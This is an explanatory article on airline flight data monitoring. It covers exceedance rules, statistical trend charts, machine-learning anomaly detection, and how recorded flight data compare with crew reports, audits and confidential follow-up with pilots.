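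Some faults in a rule show up as soon as someone plots the results. EOFDM describes a helicopter rule that measured how quickly the nose moved up or down at take-off, but only while the groundspeed was 15 knots or less. When an operator used it on an aircraft that did not record groundspeed, the rule gave a rate of exactly zero for many flights. Switching to airspeed, with a limit of 40 knots, gave realistic values.

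False triggers still occur once a rule is in daily use, so an analyst has to look at the other values saved with each exceedance and mark it valid or invalid. EOFDM wants people to check every high-severity exceedance. The Hong Kong regulator advises keeping the invalid ones on file, because they show what to fix. Software can do some of the checking. For example, a rule can count a ground proximity caution only if the recording shows both the sound and the light.

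Events that a rule misses are harder to find, because the software flags nothing to validate. The best clue is a crew report that clearly describes an event for which the software found no exceedance. The Hong Kong regulator treats this as a possible sign of faulty data or logic.

An airline has to choose limits partly according to how much work it can handle. British Airways found 400 to 500 exceedances a month, most very minor. The airline learns little if the limits are too loose, but Holtom warned that limits that are too tight overload the analysts and make the programme lose credibility with crews and managers.

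Sometimes one airport produces most of a rule's exceedances, because the rule flags normal flying on that airport's departure procedure. The Hong Kong regulator recommends a separate condition for that airport, so that the rule still works everywhere else. It adds that a procedure which keeps producing exceedances may itself be unsafe.

### What 46 operators said in 2023

EOFDM surveyed aircraft operators in autumn 2023 and received 46 replies. Of those who replied, 87% reported an average capture rate of 90% or more, and none reported a rate below 60%. About two-thirds processed their data themselves, and the rest used a contractor.

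Only 13% of operators had fully automated validation, while 65% used a mixture of software and manual checks. Getting from data collection to an analysis took 80% of operators one to seven days, and another 15% more than a week. By then a crew may have flown many more approaches and forgotten the details of the one in question.

Almost all the operators (98%) considered their data reliable, but they could have missed errors like the one on the A330, which can't be detected until someone compares the recording with another source. Only 57% said the parameters they recorded fully met their analysis needs. The survey was voluntary, and the operators who answered may be keener on monitoring than average, so the industry as a whole could be doing worse.

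### The event nobody had written a rule for

One case in EOFDM's guide began with a crew report. After a routine landing at a large European airport, the aircraft swung sharply to the right while still moving fast and nearly ran off the side of the runway. The airline had no rule for detecting this kind of event.

Its analysts suspected the nose-wheel steering. Pilots steer on the ground with a small hand control called a tiller. At high speed, the aircraft limits how far the nose wheel can turn, however far the pilot moves the tiller, and it allows a larger angle as it slows. A pilot who holds the tiller well over during hard braking may therefore notice little response at first, then feel the wheel turn abruptly as the limit relaxes. Nothing in the cockpit warns the pilot that the aircraft is limiting the steering.

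The analysts then searched two months of flights for use of the tiller during landing. They found that a significant number of pilots were using it well above 60 knots, against the manufacturer's recommendations. In many cases, the system had been limiting the steering angle. The safety department had not known about the habit, although the aircraft had been recording it. The airline told the manufacturer, changed its training and began to track tiller use on every landing.

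Statistical methods that detect unusual flights without a predefined rule might have found some of these landings, but a habit shared by many pilots does not look unusual. Nobody searched for it until one frightened crew filed a report.

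## Reading trends across all flights

The airline in the last example measured tiller use on every landing. Most flights never come near a limit, so a change in how crews normally fly may appear in measurements from every flight long before it appears in the exceedances.

### What a limit hides

Suppose an airline makes 1,000 landings a month and its aircraft touch down, on average, 450 metres past the start of the runway. The distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres, so about two-thirds of landings are within 100 metres of the average. A rule that flags touchdowns beyond 750 metres would catch one or two landings a month.

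If every crew starts landing 20 metres further on, the rule will flag two or three landings a month, and nobody will be able to tell that increase from chance. But the average of 1,000 landings is usually accurate to within a few metres, so the shift will be clear in the first month's average.

Crews across a whole fleet can fly badly because they are following a bad procedure. Holtom describes an airline that had misread the manufacturer's manual. Its crews added speed on the approach to allow for the full strength of the wind rather than just the headwind. In strong crosswinds they arrived too fast, and either floated along the runway or touched down with the nose too low.

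An average can hide a second group of flights. British Airways stored the highest or lowest value of certain parameters for every flight in a database called MaxVals. Its chart of the highest bank angle below 500 feet had a main peak at 3 degrees and a smaller one at 20. Every angle above 11 degrees came from the approach to runway 13 at Kai Tak, then Hong Kong's main airport, where the published procedure included a turn at low level.

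Of the 1,079 approaches at Kai Tak, 18 exceeded the 30-degree bank limit and none exceeded 35 degrees. The distribution shows that a bank of about 20 degrees was normal in the turn every crew had to make there, and that these 18 crews banked somewhat more steeply than the rest. Someone who saw only the exceedances might have blamed the crews.

The 18 exceedances are 1.7% of the 1,079 approaches, but another 1,079 would have produced a different number. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 1% to 2.6%. No approach had a bank above 35 degrees, but this does not show that one could not happen. If one approach in 360 exceeded that angle, the airline would still have a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,079.

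Measurements can also show how much margin is left before anything goes wrong. After a few incidents, British Airways analysed the clearance between the tail and the runway during take-off. It then told its Boeing 767 pilots to raise the nose more slowly, to reduce the risk of the tail hitting the runway.

### Telling a real change from noise

A count of exceedances means little without the number of flights, so analysts divide the count by the number of flights. An airline with 350 exceedances in a month of 10,000 flights has a rate of 3.5 per 100 flights. The next month's count will differ even if nothing about the flying has changed. If exceedances occur independently of each other, the count typically varies by about its own square root, which here is 19. A count within about twice that amount, from 313 to 387, would be unsurprising.

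The engineer Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s to apply this kind of reasoning to factory production. An airline's analyst would take a baseline rate from a normal period and draw limits on either side of it:

limits = baseline ± 3 × √(baseline ÷ number of flights)

With a baseline of 0.035 exceedances per flight and 10,000 flights in the month, the limits are 294 and 406 per 10,000. With only 3,000 flights, they widen to 248 and 452. Here are four invented months:

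| Month | Flights | Exceedances | Rate per 10,000 | Limits | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10,000 | 371 | 371 | 294–406 | Could easily be noise |
| February | 3,000 | 129 | 430 | 248–452 | Could easily be noise |
| March | 10,000 | 338 | 338 | 294–406 | Could easily be noise |
| April | 10,000 | 430 | 430 | 294–406 | Probably a real change |

February and April have the same rate, but only April had enough flights to make that rate surprising.

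A multiplier of 3 keeps false alarms rare even when an airline has many charts. With a multiplier of 2, chance alone would put about one month in 22 outside the limits on each chart. An airline with 65 types of event, as British Airways had, would get about three false alarms a month, compared with about two a year with a multiplier of 3. But small changes stay inside the wider limits, so analysts often also investigate a run of eight months on the same side of the baseline. Chance produces such a run in a given eight months less than 1% of the time.

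The formula underestimates random variation if exceedances come in clusters. One bad approach can trigger several rules, but counting flights with at least one exceedance solves this problem. A storm can also disrupt many approaches, and the analyst can account for that by basing the limits on how much the rate has varied from month to month.

A point outside the limits shows only that something has changed, which could be the weather, the routes or the rule itself. EOFDM considers it virtually impossible to detect trends in flight data without knowing the circumstances of the flights. It suggests adding information such as runway condition, nearby traffic and how much the crew had worked in the previous 72 hours.

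### Fewer flights, more exceedances

The COVID-19 pandemic changed many of these circumstances at once. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* (2022) covers 123,140 flights by one international airline, in three stages of eight months each. The rates and approximate intervals below follow from its counts:

| Stage | Flights | Exceedances | Rate per 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
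| June 2019 to January 2020 | 82,819 | 2,915 | 352 | 339–365 |
| February to September 2020 | 26,128 | 1,328 | 508 | 481–536 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 14,193 | 518 | 365 | 334–396 |

In the second stage, the number of exceedances fell by more than half, but their rate rose by 44%. Exceedances linked to running off a runway rose from 164 to 255 per 10,000 flights, and those during go-arounds rose from 90 to 139. A rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the third stage, the overall rate fell back close enough to its original level that chance could easily explain the difference.

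The researchers suspect that pilots lost proficiency because they were flying less. This explanation fits the second stage better than the third, when the airline flew even less but the rate fell. Retraining might explain the fall, or fewer pilots may have been sharing the remaining flights.

The mix of flights had also changed. Short-haul flying collapsed first, while demand for cargo kept the long-haul aircraft busier. The researchers divided each fleet's exceedances by all the airline's flights in that stage, when they should have used only that fleet's flights. The Airbus A320 accounted for 45% of exceedances, but perhaps only because it flew the most. The three stages also fell in different seasons, and the researchers had no weather data.

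Their statistical tests checked whether the mix of event types, flight phases and fleets differed between stages, after scaling the counts to 10,000 flights per stage. The mix did differ, with runway-excursion events making up more than their expected share in the third stage. But a mix can change without any increase in the overall rate, so the tests don't show whether flying got worse. Scaling also reduced 4,761 real exceedances to 1,225, which discarded much of the evidence.

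### Finding unusual flights without a rule

Someone still has to decide what to measure, so researchers have tried to build software that finds unusual flights without being told what to look for. One approach is clustering, which describes each flight with a list of numbers and treats that list as a point in space. Similar flights form clusters, and a flight far from any cluster is an outlier. Li's 2013 MIT thesis, *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data*, developed two versions of this method, in which experts then review the outliers.

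A small deviation that is ordinary among varied flights may be odd among nearly identical ones. Local outlier methods account for this by comparing how closely other flights cluster around a flight with how closely they cluster around that flight's neighbours.

Oehling and Barry (2019), in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, tried outlier detection on about 1.1 million approaches at a large airline. They took six values, including height, airspeed and distance from the runway's centreline, at each of the last ten nautical miles. The airline's review pilots then judged the 134 approaches with the highest outlier scores.

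The pilots considered 22 of them (16%) relevant to safety, compared with 23% of the exceedances flagged for review under the airline's own rules. One recording error caused 27 of the false alarms, and filtering it out would raise the 16% to 21%.

No reviewer had previously seen 17 of the 22. In one, the aircraft flew a full circle at very low altitude on its final approach, and nobody had thought to write a rule for that. Two others were unstable approaches that had each triggered several medium-severity exceedances. The airline reviewed only high-severity exceedances, but it could have caught both approaches without machine learning by adding up the medium-severity ones. The rules still detected far more overall, with 1,982 relevant exceedances.

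Rules also did well in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which used 674 landings by one aircraft at Detroit. Experts upheld 25 landings as abnormal:

| Method | Landings flagged | Upheld by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for an unstable approach | 22 | 22 |
| K-means clustering | 10 | 10 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 55 | 21 |
| Local outlier factor, standard threshold | 115 | 25 |
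| Local outlier factor, raised threshold | 26 | 25 |

The best method also needed a threshold, which the researchers raised after experts found that many of the 115 flagged landings were normal. Nobody reviewed the other 559 landings, so we don't know how many abnormal ones every method missed. Elsewhere in the same data, the local outlier method detected an engine that responded slowly to the throttle on two consecutive days, a problem that conventional monitoring had missed.

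An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a recording into a few numbers and rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. After training on ordinary flights, it makes larger errors on flights that differ from them, so a large error marks a flight as unusual. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation*, Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested several versions at NASA on 16,000 approaches, using anomalies that experts had validated.

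The best versions found 84% of late flap extensions, 31% of deviations from the flight path and only 9% of speed anomalies, although speed is one of the easiest things to write a rule for. Between 54% and 63% of their flags were correct. Neural networks tend to learn slow changes before rapid ones. The researchers partly corrected this by first breaking the signals into waves of different frequencies, which raised the share of late flap extensions that one version found from 54% to 84%.

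Some newer work starts from events that a rule has already found. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a fixed threshold of 1.5 g to pick out 282 hard landings from 37,929 A320 flights. For each landing they tested, they gave a language model data from the last 30 seconds, a conventional model's prediction, and the most similar hard and normal landings. The language model classified the landing and explained how the crew's handling had led to it.

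They tested this on the 282 hard landings and only 422 normal ones. That mix suits a study of explanations, but it would make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be across all flights. If a method caught 90% of hard landings and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones, 86% of its flags would be correct in that test set, but only about 6% would be correct across all 37,929 flights.

*Finding What Matters*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the organisation's system for finding similar flights. An analyst picks an example from the flight data, and the system finds flights that resemble it, much as a music recommender finds similar songs. This could have helped in the tiller case, where the analysts had one alarming landing and wanted to know whether there were others like it.

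### Why airlines keep their rules

When a rule flags an exceedance, such as a late flap extension, the analyst knows which limit the crew passed and which procedure sets that limit. An outlier score shows only that the flight was unusual, so an expert has to work out why and whether it matters. Bad weather or an instruction from a controller can make a safe flight look very unusual.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* points out that less sensitive software raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the dangerous flights. It describes work on active learning as a remedy, in which experts label selected flights and the software learns from those labels.

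The published tests also cover few kinds of aircraft. *Pneuma* (2026), which introduces a new maintenance dataset, notes that NASA's public recordings from airline service come from a single type of regional jet. Both the Detroit comparison and the autoencoder tests used those recordings. An airline with different aircraft and airports would have to retest the methods on its own flights.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals who were broadly keen on these tools. They saw a chance to study everyday flying as well as exceedances and failures. But they advised airlines to run the new tools alongside existing methods first and compare the results, and warned that the tools may treat an airline's bad habits as normal.

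## Comparing what the data show with what crews report

Crews report only a small share of the exceedances that software finds. At one large European airline, they reported about 11% of them, and 4% of those linked to running off a runway. Crews also report many things that no recorder stores, so neither source is a complete check on the other.

### Matching flight by flight

To compare the two, an analyst first pairs each report with a flight, using the date, the flight number and the aircraft's registration. The analyst then checks that the report and the exceedance describe the same event. If the software flagged late flaps and the crew reported a drunk passenger, counting the pair as a match would make reporting look better than it is. For any given type of event, each flight then falls into one of four groups:

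| Outcome | Example | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance and report | The crew reports a hard landing that the software also flagged | The airline can compare the crew's account with the measurements |
| Exceedance only | The crew exceeds the flap speed limit and files nothing | The crew did not notice, thought it too minor or kept quiet, or the exceedance is false |
| Report only | The crew smells oil in the cockpit | The aircraft has no sensor for it, nobody wrote a rule, or the airline lost the data |
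| Neither | The descent rate swings between 400 and 1,000 feet per minute | Usually nothing, but sometimes a problem that nobody has thought to look for |

The last example comes from *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which points out that neither this approach nor one flown at a steady 700 feet per minute triggers an alarm.

Flight data and crew reports of the same event may disagree. Aviation Today (2003) describes a landing at Gibraltar that damaged the aircraft's structure. The captain told investigators that he thought he had been holding the stick back. Investigators looked at 74 earlier flights and found four other landings by the same pilot, three of them at Gibraltar. In all four, he had applied full nose-down elevator shortly after touchdown. The captain may well have been sincere, because people are bad at observing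 their own habits.

Flight data can also corroborate crew reports. Recordings helped the US pilots' union support its members' complaints about controllers. The union told the Flight Safety Foundation that it had combined the recordings with radar and radio records to reconstruct unstable approaches. Similar evidence led the FAA to install a glidepath beam at one airport.

### What crews at one airline reported

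Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, in *Accidents*, matched 3,702 exceedances to air safety reports. The exceedances came from the same 123,140 flights as the COVID-19 study described earlier. Crews had filed a report for 398 of them:

| Type of accident the exceedance could lead to | Exceedances | With a report | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running off a runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4% |
| Losing control in flight | 895 | 149 | 17% |
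| Flying into terrain | 307 | 55 | 18% |
| Colliding in mid-air | 173 | 93 | 54% |

Runway events were 13 times as common as mid-air events in the flight data, but only slightly more common in these reports. A safety manager who saw only the reports would miss most of that difference. The ratio depends partly on where the airline set its limits, so the runway danger was not necessarily 13 times as great. But the runway events also had the highest average severity scores.

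Before the pandemic, 49% of the mid-air events were commands from the aircraft's collision avoidance system, which tells a crew to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Crews have to report these commands. If they reported every one, they reported only about 8 of the other 65 mid-air events, or 12%. The high figure in the table is therefore probably due more to an alarm and a duty to report than to crews being especially open about mid-air events.

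Crews did not report serious events at a much higher rate. On a severity scale like British Airways', they reported 20% of the exceedances that scored 75 or more, 6% of those between 25 and 49, and 14% of the mildest. Nichanian and colleagues attribute the higher rate for the mildest events to the many mid-air events with low scores.

Reports can also be misleading about trends. Between the eight months before the pandemic and the last eight months of the study, exceedances linked to loss of control fell from 70 to 41 per 10,000 flights. But the number that crews reported rose from 9 to 15 per 10,000 flights, because the share they reported rose from 13% to 36%. Anyone who saw only the reports would have thought the problem was getting worse. The later figure is based on only 21 reports, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The researchers attribute the rise to the airline's training and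 reporting culture, but the mix of events within the category may also have changed.

The researchers knew only whether an exceedance had a report, not what the crew had written. They also give no count of reports without an exceedance, so the study covers only two of the four groups.

### Estimating what both sources missed

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see, called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a pond, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. An airline can treat its exceedances as the first catch and its reports as the second:

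estimated total = exceedances × reports ÷ events in both

Suppose crews filed 500 reports, an invented figure, about the same types of event as the 3,702 exceedances above. With 398 matches, the software would have detected about 80% of the reported events. If it also detected the same share of unreported events, the total would be 3,702 × 500 ÷ 398, or about 4,651. Subtracting the 3,702 exceedances and the 102 events that appear only in reports leaves about 847 that neither source recorded.

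This estimate works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that the software is equally likely to find an event whether or not the crew reported it. That is seldom true in an airline. Violent events tend to appear in both sources and mild ones in neither, which makes the estimate too low. It is also too low if an analyst's call about an exceedance prompts the crew to file a report, or if a report prompts the analyst to recheck the data for the event. Near misses make the estimate too high, because crews notice them but the recorder often does not capture them, so the overlap is small.

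The uneven reporting rates in the table show how much this matters. Suppose that 77 of the 102 unmatched reports concern mid-air events, 5 concern runway events, and the other two types have 10 each. Calculating each type separately and adding the results gives about 270 events that both sources missed. Swapping the mid-air and runway figures raises the estimate to about 1,800, although the totals stay the same.

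An airline that knows what its unmatched reports are about can at least do the separate calculations. But none of those calculations can include events that neither the flight data nor the crew reports could have captured, such as a habit that crews consider normal and no rule detects.

### What 86 pilots remembered

Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots’ Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, surveyed pilots at one airline. Of 120 pilots who were due to take part in a simulator experiment, 86 filled in an anonymous questionnaire while they waited. For each of 35 kinds of event, they wrote down how many they had experienced in the past 12 months and how many of those they had reported. The unreported share is the number not reported divided by the number experienced.

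The pilots also sorted the events into four levels of severity, from "problem was solved" to "oh my gosh". The mildest level caused trouble, because some pilots entered up to 1,000 departures from standard procedures and others entered none. Both could be right. A pilot who makes 200 flights a year and counts five small deviations on each will get to 1,000, while a colleague may not think of them as deviations at all. The researchers therefore calculated the unreported share twice, once without the mildest level and once with it:

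| Event | Unreported, without the mildest level | Unreported, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach continued to landing | 97% of 32 | 99% of 103 |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 96% of 338 | 98% of 687 |
| Too close to another aircraft | 25% of 12 | 74% of 34 |
| Unruly passengers | 17% of 24 | 81% of 108 |
| Hard landing | 0% of 4 | 76% of 17 |

The 0% figure for hard landings doesn't show that pilots report every serious one. The percentages imply the same number of reports in both columns, which for hard landings is four. The 0% therefore means that pilots had four of the more serious hard landings and made four reports, some of which could have been about milder landings. Even if pilots did report all four serious landings, that would be weak evidence of their usual reporting rate, because pilots who normally reported half would still report all four one time in 16. For bird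 strikes, pilots made more reports than they had serious events, so the first calculation gave no usable answer.

A survey can also count a reported event as unreported, because an airliner has two pilots and one report is normally enough. If the captain always files it, the first officer could truthfully answer "experienced one, reported none", and half of all events would appear unreported at an airline where crews reported everything. This could explain a figure of 50%, but not one of 97%.

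The answers rely on pilots' memories of a year's flying, and the 97% is based on only one report for 32 remembered approaches. Still, it is close to the 96% of runway events that went unreported in the study by Nichanian and colleagues. The events differ, but one figure comes from pilots' memories and the other from flight recorders, so the agreement is some evidence that under-reporting of poor approaches and landings is that high.

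Short-haul pilots mainly blamed the reporting software, which was complicated and slow, while long-haul pilots mainly blamed negative feedback from their superiors. Both groups also said that reports changed nothing. The software would be the easiest of these problems to fix. Nearly half of the pilots (47%) wrote fewer reports than ten years earlier, and only 3% wrote more.

Pilots are also selective in what they report. Nichanian and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots were more willing to report problems with weather, procedures or equipment than their own errors. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from European pilots, found that the number of reports depended on the type of error, and that incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions offered especially little to learn from.

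### Events that only the data revealed

Before routine monitoring, airlines generally relied on a pilot's judgement to decide whether a landing had been hard enough, or an engine hot enough, to need an inspection. Congressional auditors listed this reliance among the gaps that monitoring filled, in the report that the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted. Recordings show the force of the landing and how long the engine was too hot, without depending on anyone's memory.

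Crews can report a hard landing more easily than a habit, because they no longer notice the habit. On 31 May 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the gust lock on. The gust lock holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft is parked, to protect them from wind damage. The jet ran off the end of the runway, hit a ravine and burned, killing all seven people on board.

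The crew would have discovered the lock if they had done the flight control check, in which a pilot moves each control from stop to stop before take-off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, examined data from the aircraft's QAR and found that the pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the pilots' control checks for 176 recorded take-offs, including the last. They made two complete checks and 16 partial ones. Eight of these, including both complete checks, came in the first 14 take-offs, and the other ten came in the remaining 162. The pilots seem to have dropped the check gradually.

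It is hard to see who would have reported this, since the two pilots normally flew together and one of them was the company's chief pilot. The NTSB looked for figures on how often other business jet crews skipped the check and found none, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out from operators' flight data.

NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if every required control surface moved fully in both directions, allowing for sensor error. Crews made a partial check on 15.62% of flights and no valid check on another 2.03%, so 25,381 flights, more than one in six, lacked a complete check.

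The accident had little lasting effect. Crews skipped the check entirely on an average of 2.80% of flights before it and 1.47% afterwards, but the rate was back up to 2.03% by December 2015, and the rate of partial checks hardly changed. Part of the fall may have come before the accident, since the highest monthly rate by far was 6.29%, in January 2013.

Some of the partial checks may not have been the crews' fault, because manufacturers describe the check in different ways. But NBAA says that only 1% of business aircraft operators had a monitoring programme at the time. Those operators were probably more careful than most, so the true rate of skipped and partial checks across business aviation could be higher. Nobody knows why the crews skipped the check, largely because the data were anonymous, according to the aviation magazine Flying. Without that anonymity, however, many operators would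 not have shared their data.

Crews with no bad habits can also miss an event. According to a set of case studies from NBAA, a crew may not realise that it flew too fast for the flap setting, or may misjudge how fast it was going. The airline discovered the high-speed nose-wheel steering described earlier only because it had both a crew's report and the recordings.

### Events that only people can report

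Flight recorders don't capture events that the aircraft has no sensor for, such as fumes in the cabin. Cabin air usually comes from the engines, and oil can leak into it. *Health consequences of exposure to aircraft contaminated air and fume events* explains that aircraft carry no system for detecting contaminated air, so nobody can give an accurate rate for these events. Many also go unreported. People may not notice the smell if the contamination builds up slowly, and nobody will detect or report long exposure to low doses.

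Flight data can look normal even when a crew has misunderstood a clearance, which is an instruction or permission from a controller. Suppose a controller clears a crew to descend to 6,000 feet, but the crew hears 5,000, sets that altitude in the autopilot and levels off there. A rule that compares the aircraft's altitude with the selected altitude would detect no deviation, although the aircraft is 1,000 feet below where the controller expects it. The pilots may not know about the error unless the controller tells them.

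Flight data may also fail to show fatigue or confusion. A tired crew may fly a normal approach but be unable to cope with anything unexpected. A crew may also spend two minutes unsure what the autopilot is doing, then work it out before the aircraft goes off course. Only the pilots can tell the airline what they intended to do and how close the flight came to going wrong. However, in the survey by Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots left 96% of the more serious cases of fatigue, illness or stress unreported, so crew reports are also a poor source of this information.

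Airlines can recover some of this from crew rosters and from radar data or aircraft position broadcasts, which EOFDM suggests combining with flight data. A roster can show that a pilot had been on duty for 11 hours, but not how alert the pilot was.

Reports are also better for working out how an event developed. Kaya and Sujan used 195 safety reports from a single airline to study how variation in normal work affects whether an approach is stable. *Towards more integrated safety management tools for airlines* combined the two sources in a small dataset from one airline and found links between human factors in crew reports and deviations in flight data. For example, an airline might learn from such links that late descents go together with complaints about rushed briefings, even where it cannot match individual flights.

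### Watching from the jump seat

An airline can also run a line operations safety audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat during ordinary flights. Crews take part voluntarily, the observer's notes are anonymous, and the airline's management and the pilots' association jointly sponsor the audit. The method came from a University of Texas project in the 1990s that put observers on 480 Delta flights.

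By 2013, The LOSA Collaborative, which collects these observations, had more than 20,000 from over 70 airlines. Its chief executive, James Klinect, presented the results at a Flight Safety Foundation conference. On 49% of flights, the observer had recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory or leaving out an altitude callout.

Crews that broke procedures on purpose also made more mistakes by accident. Flights with no intentional departure from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of outside threats, such as bad weather, so harder flights probably do not explain the difference. But this does not prove that skipping a callout causes other errors, because careless crews may do both more often.

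The observers saw an unstable approach on 4% of flights. Crews went around in only 3% of those cases, landed uneventfully in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centreline in 10%. About 70% of the unstable approaches had no clear outside cause and came from poor manual flying. The pilot who was not flying was less likely to speak up about those than about approaches disrupted by weather or a controller. So pilots find it easier to mention an outside problem than a colleague's flying, in the cockpit as well as in reports.

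One of Klinect's examples belongs in the "neither" group. A controller told a Boeing 777 crew to keep 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet. The crew set 126 knots without telling the controller, so the aircraft behind could have been catching up. An exceedance rule for unstable approaches would not have flagged this, because the crew slowed down early to be stable, and the captain was unlikely to report it.

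Klinect admits that observers cannot know what crews are thinking. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer codes it as a single intentional error, which may be wrong. Some crews discuss breaking procedures in front of the observer, but others presumably behave better than usual, so the 49% could be an underestimate. The audits also cover relatively few flights. The whole archive took 17 years to build and holds about a sixth as many flights as the two years of data from one airline that Nichanian and colleagues studied.

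*Reporting of unintended events in an intensive care unit* found a similar gap in a hospital. Observers recorded far more events than staff reported, and the two sets of events differed in type. The study covered one unit for a short time.

### Phoning pilots at random

NASA tried to avoid relying on pilots who choose to report by selecting pilots at random. From April 2001 to December 2004, interviewers for its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) telephoned these pilots and asked how much they had flown in a recent period, usually 60 days, and how many times they had experienced certain events, such as a bird strike or an engine failure. Dividing the number of events by the amount of flying gives a rate, which voluntary reports cannot provide. A survey can also reach private pilots, whose aircraft often record little data.

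NASA had expected the survey to become permanent. Congressional auditors concluded in March 2009 that its design was appropriate but that problems with sampling and other matters complicated the analysis. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, was harsher. Its report, *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, shows how a few absurd answers could greatly inflate the count of a rare event. Pilots reported 541 accidental landings without clearance at airports with a working control tower. One pilot, who had flown fewer than 14 flights in the period, accounted for 303 of them. Without that pilot and three others who gave high numbers, the total falls to 178.

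Some of these may have been typing errors, and a simple check during the call would have caught many of them. Pilots also rounded their answers to numbers ending in 0 or 5, which people tend to do when they can't remember. The invitation letter suggested that pilots have their logbooks ready, but the reviewers found no record of whether anyone used them.

The survey's design also had faults. The sample contained too many pilots of large wide-body aircraft and too few pilots of small aircraft. According to the National Research Council, some questions were vague or had several parts, and others asked for things a pilot could know only from an analysis after the flight. Analysts also could not link an event to the type of aircraft, so they could not tell whether a high rate came from one kind of flying. Researchers therefore need both pilot surveys and flight data, because each can answer some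 questions that the other cannot.

NASA mainly wanted to measure trends, which can still be accurate if the bias in the answers stays the same. If pilots always overstated bird strikes by a fifth, a real rise of 10% would still appear as 10%. But the reviewers thought some biases could have changed during the survey. The questions mixed several kinds of flying, whose proportions could shift, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have changed how pilots judged events. The reviewers saw only a version of the data that NASA had edited to protect the pilots' identities, and they advised against using it to calculate rates or trends.

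## Asking the crew why, in confidence

Flight data rarely show why an aircraft was too fast or too low, so the airline has to ask the pilots. Pilots have little reason to be frank with someone who might punish them. Many airlines therefore leave the conversation to a gatekeeper, a trusted person who is the only one able to link an exceedance to a crew.

Under European guidance, managers and pilots' representatives should both sign a written procedure for asking crews about events in confidence. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum's *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015) covers what they must settle, including who may see the data, how to approach a crew and when the airline may withdraw confidentiality.

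### From an exceedance to a conversation

Suppose neither pilot filed a report about the invented evening approach described earlier, and an analyst has confirmed the exceedance. The analyst first checks that there is no report. The UK CAA warns that an airline can otherwise run two investigations of the same incident, each with only part of the evidence. If the first officer had filed a report, the safety manager would already know who was flying and could follow up in the usual way.

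The airline then decides whether to call the crew about the event. Most events do not warrant a call. Under the *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, those events close automatically. The FAA gives the example of an airline that counts every bank angle above 45 degrees but considers contacting the crew only at 60 degrees.

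EOFDM recommends writing down the criteria for calling a crew in advance, so that the choice is objective and pilots can trust it. Choosing by severity alone would miss mild events that keep happening. The UK CAA lists kinds of event that a conversation can help to explain, such as hurried approaches at busy airports, unreported hard landings and inappropriate use of autopilot modes. IFALPA also allows calls to several crews about a trend. If half the arrivals on the runway used in the evening are fast at 1,000 feet, five short conversations will probably explain more than one long one. But IFALPA warns that calls lose their value if there are too many, and it wants the airline and the union to track the number of calls and how useful each one is.

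If they decide to call the crew, the analyst sends the gatekeeper the recording labelled with a code instead of names. In American programmes, the software hides anything that could identify the crew at an early stage of processing, and the gatekeeper can look up the names only for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. This guidance dates from 2004, but the FAA still lists it as active.

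The gatekeeper phones, emails or writes to the pilots, or arranges to meet them. The UK CAA advises doing this while the crew still remembers the flight, but the analysis alone often takes several days.

Under IFALPA's agreement, pilots can decline to talk, and the airline may not punish them for it. Those who agree can expect questions about controllers, weather, technical faults, other traffic and their own lapses. The caller can also offer praise, such as for a well-flown recovery from windshear, a sudden change in the wind. If the law required a report, as it did for this approach, the gatekeeper asks the pilots to file one late. IFALPA wants the airline to treat that report as if it were on time.

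The pilots may also look at the recording, and the UK CAA suggests showing it to them as graphs and animations. By 1999, British Airways was working through the pilots' union to send crews a few minutes of data from the more serious events, with an animation program on a floppy disk that they could run at home.

After the conversation, the gatekeeper writes up the causes without names. IFALPA wants one copy to go to the monitoring group and another to the crew, and nothing to go on a pilot's personal file. The record for the evening approach might read:

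> The controller asked for 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and there was a tailwind. The first officer was busy with the landing checklist at 1,000 feet. The captain briefly considered going around but continued because the runway was long and dry.

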